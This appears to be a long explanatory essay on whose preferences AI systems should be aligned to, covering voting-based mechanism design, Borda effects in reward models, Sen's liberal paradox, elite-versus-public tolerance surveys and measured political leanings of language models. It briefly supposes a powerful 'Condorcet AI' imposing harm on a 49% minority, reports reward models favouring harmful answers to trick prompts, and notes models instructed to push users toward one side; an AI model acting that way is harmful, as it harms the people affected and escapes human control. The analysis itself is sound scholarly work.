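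| Rule | Rich player, gives 5 of 10 | Poor player, gives 4 of 4 | Poor player, gives 1 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, the player who gave 1 coin and kept 3 finishes the round with 8.6 coins, while those who gave everything finish with 5.6. Each contributed coin returns 0.4 coins to the person who gave it. When Koster and colleagues tried this rule on people, contributions fell over the ten rounds. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin contributed, and the rich player's contributions rose under it.

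Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the return depends on wealth. In the example, the poor player who gave 1 coin would get back about 1.96 coins for giving one more, while the rich player would get back about 0.98, a slight loss. This fits the experiment, where poorer players soon learned to give more but the rich player's contributions stayed flat, leaving less money to share.

### Training on simulated voters

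Training a system on live games would have taken too long and cost too much, so the researchers first built simulated players, small neural networks that learned to imitate about 4,000 earlier participants. Each network took in everyone's coins, contributions and payouts, and predicted how much its player would contribute next.

The simulated players also needed a way to vote. Pilot games had shown that people's votes depended mostly on their payouts relative to the coins they started with. Koster and colleagues therefore set the chance of a vote for rule A over rule B at

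P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the player's total relative payouts under each rule. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with payouts in place of scores. A lead of 1 gives rule A an 80% chance of the vote.

The researchers then trained another network to divide the fund. In each round, it received the four players' coins and contributions and produced four shares that added up to 1. Its rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the three rules and various mixtures of them. In each of 10,000 training steps, the researchers paired 512 simulated games under the network with 512 under the rival rule, obtained 2,048 votes, and adjusted the network to win more of them. The objective was the number of votes, not the number of elections won, so a fourth vote in a group counted as much as a third.

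The resulting policy was broadly liberal egalitarian. It offset unequal starting wealth by paying people according to the share of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. In the example, the poor player who gave 1 of 4 coins would receive close to zero instead of 2. The policy thus combined redistribution, which people usually associate with the left, with a harsh penalty for free riding that many on the right would approve of.

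The researchers then recruited new players in Britain and the United States. Each group played ten rounds under the trained policy and ten under a rival, without a description of either, then voted on which to play again. A policy's share of the vote set its chance of being used in the bonus rounds, so nobody could gain by voting for the policy they liked less. The preprint by Koster and colleagues gives the vote shares for each level of starting inequality.

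| Coins for each poorer player (the rich player has 10) | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| All versions | 66.1% | 60.8% | 54.5% |

The overall figures come from 513 of 776 votes, 450 of 740 and 951 of 1,744. In the last contest, the totals for the five versions add up to 1,768 votes, which would lower the share to 53.8%. The policy also won 62.4% of the votes against 61 former players, whom Koster and colleagues had trained to divide the fund themselves and paid £2 per vote.

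### How far the result depended on the set-up

The trained policy lost to the liberal egalitarian rule when inequality was greatest. Koster and colleagues combine the two most unequal versions, in which the policy won 47.4% of the vote, and conclude that there was no reliable difference. That is reasonable, since members of a group share the same experience, so their votes are not independent. Still, there is no evidence that a majority preferred the policy in the most unequal version.

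The simulated voters did not predict this pattern. According to the preprint, the policy won 51% to 52% of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule in all five versions, while its support among real voters ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by a team that includes several of the same researchers, cautions that results from simulated societies are only as good as the model of the people in them. Even when a developer sincerely aims for majority alignment, the system learns from an estimate of what the majority wants.

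The composition of the electorate mattered too. In a questionnaire after the vote, the best predictor of a player's choice was which rule they thought would leave them personally better off. In the example, self-interest would lead the rich player to vote for the libertarian rule and the three poorer players to vote for the liberal egalitarian one. If three players instead had 10 coins and gave 5 each, while one had 4 and gave them all, the libertarian rule would pay each rich player 8 coins and the liberal egalitarian rule would pay them 6.1. The libertarian rule would then win by three votes to one. Real players would also change their contributions, but the calculation shows that a different mix of voters could easily reverse the result.

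However, the poorer majority did not simply vote to take everything. The researchers trained a second policy on simulated players who, instead of imitating people, adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings. In the unequal versions, this policy paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played, the rich players stopped contributing and everyone earned less. The original policy won 57.2% of the votes across all versions. The rich player had some protection because the others needed that player's 10 coins. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as a small religious group, would have no comparable protection from a hostile majority.

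The result also depended on which rivals the policy faced. The researchers trained it to beat one opponent and tested it mainly against three rules of their own choosing. A policy that wins those contests might lose to a rule they did not test. Koster and colleagues present the choice of competitors as one way people keep control over the process, but that choice also gives researchers influence over what the majority can approve.

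Researchers can also leave voters out. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a system that set taxes in a simulated economy where players gathered materials and built houses. Its designers set it to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, and the resulting taxes were close to those recommended by an established economic theory. The designers chose both values and how to trade them off, so this is a form of elite alignment, even though its policy was also redistributive.

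Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They consider the danger smaller in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective, much as laws often protect minorities from elected governments. They did not test these protections.

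The researchers gave the network no memory of earlier rounds and made it treat all four seats alike, so it cannot learn to penalize a particular seat or punish a player for past rounds. But it receives each player's starting coins, so it could still disadvantage richer players as a group, as the second policy did. The researchers also reject any form of "AI government". They think people should inspect a policy before it is used, and elected representatives should decide whether to adopt it.

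### What future business leaders would choose

An elite electorate might want a different policy. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) studied 271 MBA students at Cornell University, whom they consider future members of the American elite. The students divided $6 between two workers who had competed at an encryption task, and kept none of it themselves. The winner started with the full $6 and the loser with nothing.

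In one condition a coin toss picked the winner, and in another the better performer won. In a third, a coin toss again picked the winner, but each dollar taken from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents. The main comparisons use each student's first decision. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the gap between their earnings divided by the total. It is 0 for an equal split and 1 if the winner keeps everything.

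| | MBA students | Average Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Gini when luck decided | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gini when performance decided | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Increase in Gini when redistribution was wasteful | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The first two figures for average Americans pool four representative samples, while the third comes from one. When luck decided the winner, the MBA students' average corresponds to about $4.28 for the winner, compared with $3.88 in the pooled samples. When performance decided the winner, the gap between the two groups was about 12 cents.

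So the students were more willing to let people keep what they had won by chance. They also paid more attention to efficiency, meaning the total money left after redistribution. Merit influenced them less than it influenced the public. Switching from luck to performance raised the students' Gini by 0.18, compared with 0.28 in the pooled samples.

The evidence on luck is weaker than the pooled average suggests. The students accepted significantly more luck-based inequality than two of the four representative samples, but did not differ significantly from the other two, one of which had a slightly higher Gini. The efficiency result is clearer, although it rests on one comparison sample. Americans in that sample with household incomes above $100,000 also responded to the cost, with an increase of 0.17, so many people with high incomes may share this concern.

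Preuss and colleagues classified only 23% of the students as libertarians, who left earnings unchanged whatever the cause. Another 23% were meritocrats, who equalised earnings after a coin toss but rewarded performance, and 10% were egalitarians. The largest group, 44%, fitted none of these types, compared with 19% in the pooled samples. Many of these unclassified students redistributed more after luck than after performance but still let the lucky winner keep a premium.

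A policy trained on these students' votes would probably leave more inequality in place and avoid rules that discourage the rich player from contributing. This is only a guess, because voters in Koster's game had their own money at stake and mostly voted in their own interest. An MBA student who received 2 coins while someone else received 10 might well vote like anyone else in that position. The students also all came from one business school, and political or academic elites may have other preferences. Both experiments concern money, so neither shows whether a majority or an elite would do more to protect personal freedom.

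### Pooled comparisons do not produce majority rule

Companies that train chatbots on human preferences usually pool comparisons between many pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them, rather than holding elections between two whole policies. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when the ratings depend on "hidden context", which is information the reward model lacks, such as the rater's identity. They prove that the standard method then ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count.

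An option's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another option. The link to reward models comes from the way training fits the scores. If we leave out a small technical correction, the best fit satisfies this equation for every option a:

Σ exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)) = Σ p(a, b)

Here r_a and r_b are reward scores, p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, and Σ sums over every other option b. The left side is the number of wins the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a, and the right side is a's actual number of wins. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, the option with the most actual wins must receive the highest score.

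With two options, the Borda winner is also the majority's choice, as in the earlier case where 60% of raters preferred abolishing the death penalty. With three options, the Borda winner can differ from the majority's first choice. Suppose raters compare answers about cannabis that support a ban, regulated sale or no restrictions, and 51% rank them ban > regulated sale > no restrictions, while 49% rank them regulated sale > no restrictions > ban.

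| Option | Share preferring it to a ban | Share preferring it to regulation | Share preferring it to leaving free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Regulate | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| Leave free | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.49 |

A majority ranks the ban first, so it beats each alternative in a direct vote, but regulation has the highest Borda count. Solving the equation gives regulation a score about 0.71 higher than the ban's. The reward model would therefore predict that 67% of raters prefer regulation to a ban, when only 49% do. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to support each option, training with β = 0.1 (a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model) would make it support regulation more than 99.9% of the time.

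*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats such outcomes as a known weakness of Borda counting, which can reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same tendency more favourably, as a preference for compromises over polarising answers backed by narrow majorities. Neither description implies a bias towards freedom. In the cannabis example, the Borda count replaces a ban with something more permissive. If we swap "ban" and "leave free" in both rankings, the Borda count selects regulation even though a narrow majority wants no restrictions.

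The result depends on which options are listed, as it did in Koster's game. No rater's first choice is to leave cannabis unrestricted, but if the developer removes that option, the ban beats regulation by 51 to 49. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the 51% group claimed to prefer no restrictions to regulation, regulation's total would fall to 0.98 and the ban would win with 1.02.

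A compromise in this sense may still hurt some people badly, because the Borda count uses rankings and doesn't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This spares the majority a minor annoyance, but poorer students may lose their best chance of affording a degree.

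The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give every option any score, and changing these conditions can change the result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and others that the method does follow pairwise majorities when only one person judges each comparison. The cannabis example doesn't meet that condition, because many raters judge the same three options. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Ge and others found that if the reward must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the fitted model can rank one option above another even though every voter prefers the second.

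*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can give an enormous range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. The Borda result is therefore more useful for explaining how pooled ratings can depart from majority rule than for predicting what a particular chatbot will say.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effects of hidden context using a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They measured how often reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one when a prompt tried to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The rate was 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness ratings and 25.1% for the one trained on both kinds.

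They propose giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, so that disagreement among raters remains visible. Judging answers by the low end of that range reduced the failure rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A developer could use the same method to find political questions that divide raters, but would still have to decide whether the chatbot should follow the majority, offer a compromise or present both views.

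## Whether majority or elite preferences protect personal freedom

Critics of majority alignment expect majorities to protect personal freedom badly, for these reasons:

1. On some questions, most people want to restrict speech or conduct that they dislike.
2. A majority-aligned system learns to produce what most people prefer, including what they prefer for others.
3. Its training objective gives no special protection to the people whose speech or conduct the majority dislikes.
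4. The system will therefore recommend restrictions on those people.

A companion argument favours elites:

1. Educated and politically active people put up with unpopular speech and conduct more readily than the general public does.
2. An elite-aligned system learns to produce what those people prefer.
3. That system will therefore recommend fewer restrictions.

The argument that majority preferences fail to protect personal freedom relies partly on surveys of what majorities want and partly on formal proofs about how a system combines preferences. The argument that elite preferences do protect it relies almost entirely on surveys.

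### Sen's proof about unanimous preferences

A cautious developer might let preferences settle a question only where everyone agrees. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that even unanimous preferences can conflict with a very small amount of liberty. He starts from a familiar complaint about majority rule, that society should let you have pink walls if you want them, even if most of the community would prefer white.

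Sen's example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would sooner read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort, and he would sooner read it himself than see it go to waste. Their rankings are:

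- Prude: nobody reads > Prude reads > Lewd reads
- Lewd: Prude reads > Lewd reads > nobody reads

A liberal would let each man decide about his own reading. The choice between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads" concerns only Prude's reading, and he prefers "nobody reads". The choice between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" concerns only Lewd's, and he prefers "Lewd reads". Free choice therefore leads to "Lewd reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so a rule that respects unanimous preferences must reject "Lewd reads". A rule that respects both free choice and unanimous preferences can't pick any of the three outcomes, because it rejects each one in favor of another.

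The general proof is short. Sen wants a rule that can pick an outcome whatever rankings people hold. The Pareto condition forbids the rule to pick an outcome if everyone prefers some other available one. Minimal liberalism gives at least two people control over one pair of outcomes each, so that the rule never picks whichever of the pair that person likes less. Suppose Ann controls the choice between w and x, Ben controls the choice between y and z, and they rank the four outcomes like this:

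- Ann: z > w > x > y
- Ben: x > y > z > w

Ann's right eliminates x, because she prefers w. Ben's right eliminates z, because he prefers y. Both prefer x to y, which eliminates y, and both prefer z to w, which eliminates w. The same happens in a larger society if everyone else also prefers x to y and z to w. If the two pairs share an outcome, three outcomes are enough, as with the novel.

The conflict arises only if people care about each other's private lives. If Prude cared only about his own reading and Lewd only about his own, "Lewd reads" would suit them both. They could also agree that Prude reads the book and Lewd does not, but someone would then have to check what each man reads at home, which a liberal would be unlikely to welcome.

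Sen's result applies to majority voting, which satisfies the Pareto condition because an option that everyone prefers also wins a vote. But it applies equally to a panel of ten philosophers whose unanimous preferences a developer has promised to follow. The result supports the premise that combined preferences can override private choices, but not the claim that an elite's combined preferences are safer.

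### Mishra's application to human feedback

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies this result and an older one by the economist Kenneth Arrow to training on human feedback. Arrow showed that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four modest conditions at once: following unanimous preferences, ranking two options without regard to a third, producing a consistent order, and giving no single person all the power.

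Mishra illustrates the difficulty with three groups of raters who rank three possible answers: 30% rank them 1 > 2 > 3, 45% rank them 2 > 3 > 1, and 25% rank them 3 > 1 > 2. Answer 1 beats answer 2 by 55 to 45, answer 2 beats answer 3 by 75 to 25, and answer 3 beats answer 1 by 70 to 30, so whichever answer the developer picks, a majority prefers another. Counting first choices selects answer 2, while dropping the answer with the fewest first choices and transferring its votes selects answer 1. In such a case, "what the majority wants" depends on the voting rule, and Mishra recommends that developers publish theirs.

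Mishra concludes from Sen's theorem that democratic training cannot guarantee control over private ethical preferences to more than one rater. In his example, the possible answers are that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, or that the matter is complicated. Rater A ranks them complicated > fascist > not fascist, and rater B ranks them not fascist > complicated > fascist. These rankings do not produce a conflict, however. Mishra gives rater B control over both protected choices, and the answer "not fascist" satisfies B's preference in each. It is also consistent with the raters' shared preference for "complicated" over "fascist".

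Reproducing Sen's conflict would require A to control the choice between "fascist" and "complicated", and B to rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last. Someone might rank the answers that way, perhaps because they hate evasive ones. The theorem is sound either way, but a chatbot's verdict on a political party is hardly a private matter, so it is an odd thing to put in a protected sphere. Mishra's other example, of a student who uses a chatbot in class and does not want to see language they consider racist, fits better.

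Sen's theorem does not establish Mishra's stronger claim that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen proved that no rule can work for every possible set of rankings, but not how often the problematic sets occur. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that Arrow's conditions do not transfer directly to human feedback, because Arrow deals with rankings of separate options, while preference training adjusts a continuous reward.

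A chatbot can also avoid the conflict in a way that Sen's society cannot, by giving different people different answers. It can discuss *Lady Chatterley's Lover* with Lewd and leave it out of Prude's reading list. Mishra recommends "narrow" alignment, with separate models for groups who share particular values, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for learning each user's preferences. Either approach would protect users' control over their own conversations, but it wouldn't help with questions such as whether the state should ban the novel, because a ban applies to both Prude and Lewd. If a government asked a model to recommend a policy, the model would have to combine Prude's and Lewd's preferences somehow.

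### A bare majority and a very powerful system

The most extreme version of the case against majorities comes from Thomas Cederborg (2025), whose post on the online forum LessWrong, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines an AI powerful enough to impose its decisions on the world. The AI works out what billions of people would want and chooses accordingly. Cederborg calls it a "Condorcet AI" if it follows a standard rule from voting theory, which is to choose any option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote.

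Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything, and that they would find it mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That outcome beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI has to choose it. The rule counts how many people prefer an outcome, not how strongly, so the suffering of the 49% can't outweigh the mild preference of the 51%. Letting the AI choose lotteries over outcomes gives the same result, because the majority's favourite lottery is the one that makes the harm certain.

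Voting theorists designed the rule for electing people to offices with limited powers. In ordinary politics, a narrow majority that persecutes nearly half the population risks resistance, court cases and perhaps civil war, and few would accept those risks for something they barely want. Cederborg argues that a sufficiently powerful AI would remove those risks, and with them the majority's reason to hold back.

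The obvious remedy is to count how much people care. The AI could score every outcome for each person, rescale the scores so that everyone's have the same variance, and add them up. Cederborg objects that this gives enormous power to anyone with sufficiently strange preferences. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and Bob scores one of them 1 and the rest 0. His scores have a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so rescaling raises his favourite's score to about √N. Someone who scores half the outcomes 1 and half 0 has a standard deviation of ½, so after rescaling the gap between their best and worst outcomes is only 2. With 10²² outcomes, Bob outvotes 50 billion such people, regardless of which outcome he prefers.

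Another remedy is to have representatives of each person negotiate, knowing that one randomly drawn ballot will decide any vote. The 51% would then drop their plan, since they would face a 49% chance that the minority's choice wins. A version of a well-known proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky works like this. But random voting rewards threats. If Bill wants everyone else to suffer, even a tiny chance that his ballot is drawn is alarming, so the others will make concessions to change his vote, and he can demand more if he wants worse harm.

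Forbidding the representatives to propose anything that makes someone worse off would leave them no permissible options, because with billions of people, every possible action harms someone, and so does doing nothing. Cederborg concludes that these designs all fail to give individuals meaningful influence over the AI's goals for them. Such influence is close to the private sphere in Sen's theorem, although Cederborg is concerned with torture as well as minor personal choices such as wallpaper.

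The argument depends on a single majority that agrees about everything, but real majorities change from one issue to the next. It also doesn't describe any existing chatbot. A narrow majority's first choice can lose when raters' comparisons are pooled, as in the cannabis example, although with two options and no penalty, 51% of raters do determine the result. Even then, a user can ignore the chatbot's advice.

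In the comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a reader objected that nobody is likely to build such a system first, because an AI that follows instructions would be easier to make and developers would rather serve their own goals than everyone's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that building an AI to optimise humanity's combined preferences would go against the incentives of every developer with a realistic chance of doing so. Cederborg replied to the reader that an instruction-following system might only be a first step, and that a coalition of governments could later decide what to build. If the sceptics are right, the more likely alternative to majority alignment is elite alignment, with the developer as the elite.

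### Rights as limits on what preferences can decide

Liberals usually respond to the danger of majorities by removing some questions from the vote. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps that defeat claims about the general good, and Robert Nozick described them as constraints on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. In Sen's example, this means dropping the Pareto condition for private matters, so Lewd reads the novel and Prude does not, although both would have preferred the reverse. A reply in the tradition of John Stuart Mill applies unanimity only to choosing the code of rights and to the choices people make while obeying it.

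Dworkin thought that judges should give less weight to the majority's wishes when minority rights are at stake. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) applies this idea to language models, which it calls "majoritarian machines" because a minority view on a controversial question is unlikely to appear in a model's output unless society decides to protect it. A model's developers could follow the same approach as Dworkin's judges.

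A developer could try to protect personal freedom when collecting ratings. Raters normally judge answers meant for strangers, which invites preferences about how other people live, the kind that create the conflict in Sen's proof. The developer could instead ask raters which answer they would want for themselves, or leave comparisons about other people's religion or sexuality out of the reward model's training data. It could also write the protections into a constitution. None of these steps guarantees that freedom will be protected, because preference optimisation trades one consideration against another, while a right is supposed to hold however much reward a violation would bring.

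Someone still has to decide which rights to protect. Philosophers who apply John Rawls's work to AI argue that developers should look for principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it in. People hold reasonable but conflicting moral views, and a machine that enforced one of them would impose it on everyone else.

Human rights are one possible basis for agreement, because people can support them for religious or secular reasons. But the rights with the widest support mostly protect people from violence and interference, and they give little guidance on many other questions. Rights to goods such as healthcare or education would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. People may also agree on a word such as "fairness" but mean different things by it.

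Another approach is to consider which principles people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own beliefs or position in society. Almost anyone there would reject the Condorcet AI, because they would face a 49% chance of being among its victims in exchange for a slight pleasure if they turned out to be in the majority. The veil is less useful for cannabis or hate speech, because people who ignore their own position can still disagree about how much harm these do.

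Limits on what preferences can decide are also political choices. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a safety boundary prevents a model from expressing some viewpoints. It asks researchers to report what they have constrained, who defined the constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. A rule against hateful answers may protect one religious minority and silence another whose doctrine the drafters consider hateful. Such limits weaken the claim that majority alignment must lead to oppression, but they do so by giving a small group of drafters the power to decide which freedoms count.

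### Which elite, and which freedom

The evidence that elites are more tolerant goes back to the American anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed a national sample of nearly 5,000 people and about 1,500 community leaders, such as mayors, newspaper publishers and heads of local organisations, for *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties* (1955). On his scale of tolerance, 66% of the leaders were in the most tolerant group, compared with 31% of the public. About half of the leaders would have let an admitted communist give a speech in their town, compared with roughly a quarter of the public.

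In *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964), the political scientist Herbert McClosky compared about 3,000 delegates and alternates to the 1956 party conventions with a national sample of nearly 1,500 adults. Both groups supported free speech in the abstract, with 89% agreeing that everyone should have it whatever their views. But half of the public agreed that a book with wrong political views did not deserve to be published, compared with 18% of the delegates. Similarly, 28% of the public and 7% of the delegates agreed that the majority has the right to abolish minorities if it wants to.

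These results support a premise of each argument, since they show a restrictive public and a more tolerant elite. They also suggest that what a developer asks people to rate matters. Either group's ratings of general principles might produce a chatbot that praises free speech, but the two groups' ratings of answers about a particular book could produce quite different chatbots.

Measured tolerance also depends on which groups a survey asks about. Stouffer asked mainly about communists, socialists and atheists, and people may tolerate a group only because they do not much mind it. When John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus (1979) let respondents name the group they liked least, they concluded that much of the apparent growth in American tolerance since the 1950s was illusory. People had become less worried about communists, but many were still ready to restrict whichever group they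 now disliked. A tolerant elite may also have its own disliked groups, which a survey about communists would miss.

*The Fallacy of Democratic Elitism* (1991), by Paul Sniderman and colleagues, challenges the comparison between elites and the public more directly. Using surveys of Canadian citizens and political elites, they found that elites from competing parties differed more from each other over civil liberties than elites as a whole differed from the public. The average tolerance of elites therefore offers little protection, because civil liberties depend on which party's elite holds power. The equivalent question for a language model is which company's staff write the codebook and how varied their politics are.

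In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies and compared them with other groups, including wealthy campaign donors. The technology entrepreneurs favoured redistribution, socially liberal policies and free trade, but opposed much government regulation of business, including regulation of the labour market. Few other members of the economic elite held this combination of views. The MBA students studied by Preuss and colleagues, for example, were more willing than many Americans to leave inequality in place.

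A system trained on these entrepreneurs' preferences would probably defend same-sex marriage and high taxes on the rich, and oppose rules that make it harder to dismiss workers. Whether this counts as more freedom depends on which freedoms one measures. These positions are fairly good for freedom in private life. Weaker labour law would also give employers some freedom, but employees who can lose their jobs over a political post might well feel less free to speak.

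The entrepreneurs also do not rate the answers themselves. Mishra reports that OpenAI chose raters whose judgments agreed with its researchers', and that about half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. The raters are neither a cross-section of users nor the kind of elite Stouffer studied. They might hold conservative views on religion or sexuality and still pick the answers that the company's instructions favour.

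The argument for elites holds only for some elites and some freedoms. Convention delegates in the 1950s would probably have produced a chatbot more willing to defend an unpopular book than the general public would have. But we can infer little from this about how today's company staff would handle a question about hate speech, because some educated people favour legal limits on it to protect the same minorities that critics of majority rule want to protect.

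### Models beside voters, legislators and judges

Since neither argument settles the matter, researchers can examine the positions finished models express. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. They told each model to play the relevant role and gave it 1,221 bills, 1,749 court cases and 46 survey questions. They then placed models and people on common scales, using methods political scientists developed for human votes.

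The three comparisons gave different results. Among legislators, the models were spread across most of the gap between the two parties on the main partisan dimension, and they were liberal on a second dimension that political scientists usually associate with civil rights. Among the justices, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, though most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates. Those similar rates are less informative than they look because many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous or nearly so.

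On the survey questions, which 60,000 voters had answered, every model was on the Democratic side. Even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat, and GPT-4o and several others were more liberal than the average strong Democrat. A single left-to-right ranking of the models would be misleading because their order changed with the task. Zhipu's GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills and among the most liberal on the survey.

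Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a moderate average can hide strong positions on particular issues. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. Most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on guns, immigration and taxes. Mistral Large was liberal on abortion and immigration but strongly conservative on policing.

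The study's summary compares the models to moderate voters with a mixture of strong views, but the survey results fit this description poorly. The researchers coded each answer as +1 for conservative or −1 for liberal and measured the variance, which is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for complete consistency. The models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side, while the median voter scored about 0.79, which corresponds to about 73%. On the survey, the typical model was as consistent as a strong partisan. The mixed pattern appears mainly on bills and court cases, where a short description often does not make clear which side is liberal.

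These results fit the preferences of an elite better than those of the majority. The median voter was to the right of the typical model on most issues. Some of this gap comes from post-training. When Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey to the base and finished versions of three models, the base versions were mostly close to the centre and the finished ones were close to strong Democrats. On the 2022 questions, Qwen 2.5 moved left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 by 1.0, on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about 7 points apart.

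The researchers take this as evidence that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the lean. This conclusion conflicts somewhat with Ceron and colleagues' earlier finding that most base models already shared the stances in their training data. The base models in the newer study gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which could mean that they are moderate or just that the survey format suits base models badly.

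The liberal side of American politics favours more freedom on some questions and less on others, so none of this measures personal freedom. A liberal answer on abortion usually leaves the decision to the woman, while one on guns usually restricts what people may own, and one on healthcare mainly concerns who pays. Adding these answers together produces a score for partisanship, and a model could move left on that score while becoming either more or less supportive of personal freedom.

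The Political Compass has a separate social scale, so the "left-libertarian" placements of GPT-3.5 and the largest Gemma model seem more relevant. They held up under a good deal of rewording, which suggests that these models seldom endorse traditional authority. But the social score combines several subjects, so it does not show whether the models would defend an offensive speaker. A model that supported legalising cannabis and banning hate speech could still score in the libertarian half.

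Labels from ordinary conversations have a similar weakness. Aldahoul and colleagues took users' questions from 1,019 real political conversations with older OpenAI models and put them to five newer models. Three other language models then labeled each reply liberal, conservative or neutral. Most replies were neutral, and every model gave more liberal replies than conservative ones. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest share of conservative replies, at 13.4%, and also leaned conservative on surveillance and privacy. The researchers describe Grok's overall pattern as consistent with a "libertarian-populist" profile. Libertarians would normally be expected to oppose surveillance, so that description is hard to defend unless Grok's conservative replies on the subject opposed it.

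A model's political lean may also influence its users less than the instructions it receives. In an experiment with 1,523 Americans, participants chatted with a model for three minutes about a proposal on guns, immigration, policing or taxes. Models told to argue for one side moved people towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than models left to behave naturally. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, although the researchers had picked models with clear leanings on each topic. Months of use might have an effect that a three-minute conversation does not.

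More direct evidence on freedom comes from asking models when a government may limit human rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than on civil and political ones. The models were least willing to accept limits on freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and equal recognition before the law, and most willing to accept them on property rights, freedom of movement and education.

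The study suggests that models may have learned to rank freedom from interference above entitlements to resources. But two of the three rights that the models gave up most easily, property and movement, are themselves largely freedoms from interference. The models' responses look more like a defense of fair legal treatment than like libertarianism. This pattern also depends on the prompt, because fairly simple changes in wording made the same models much more likely to endorse limits on rights.

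## Values chosen by the public, by a company or by experts

Several teams have tested more directly how models' positions change when someone else sets the training objective, which comparing finished models can't show. They replaced a company's values with those of a public sample, simulated citizens, a particular group of raters or a model acting as an adviser, then compared the results.

### Principles chosen by an American sample

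In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the American public to write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

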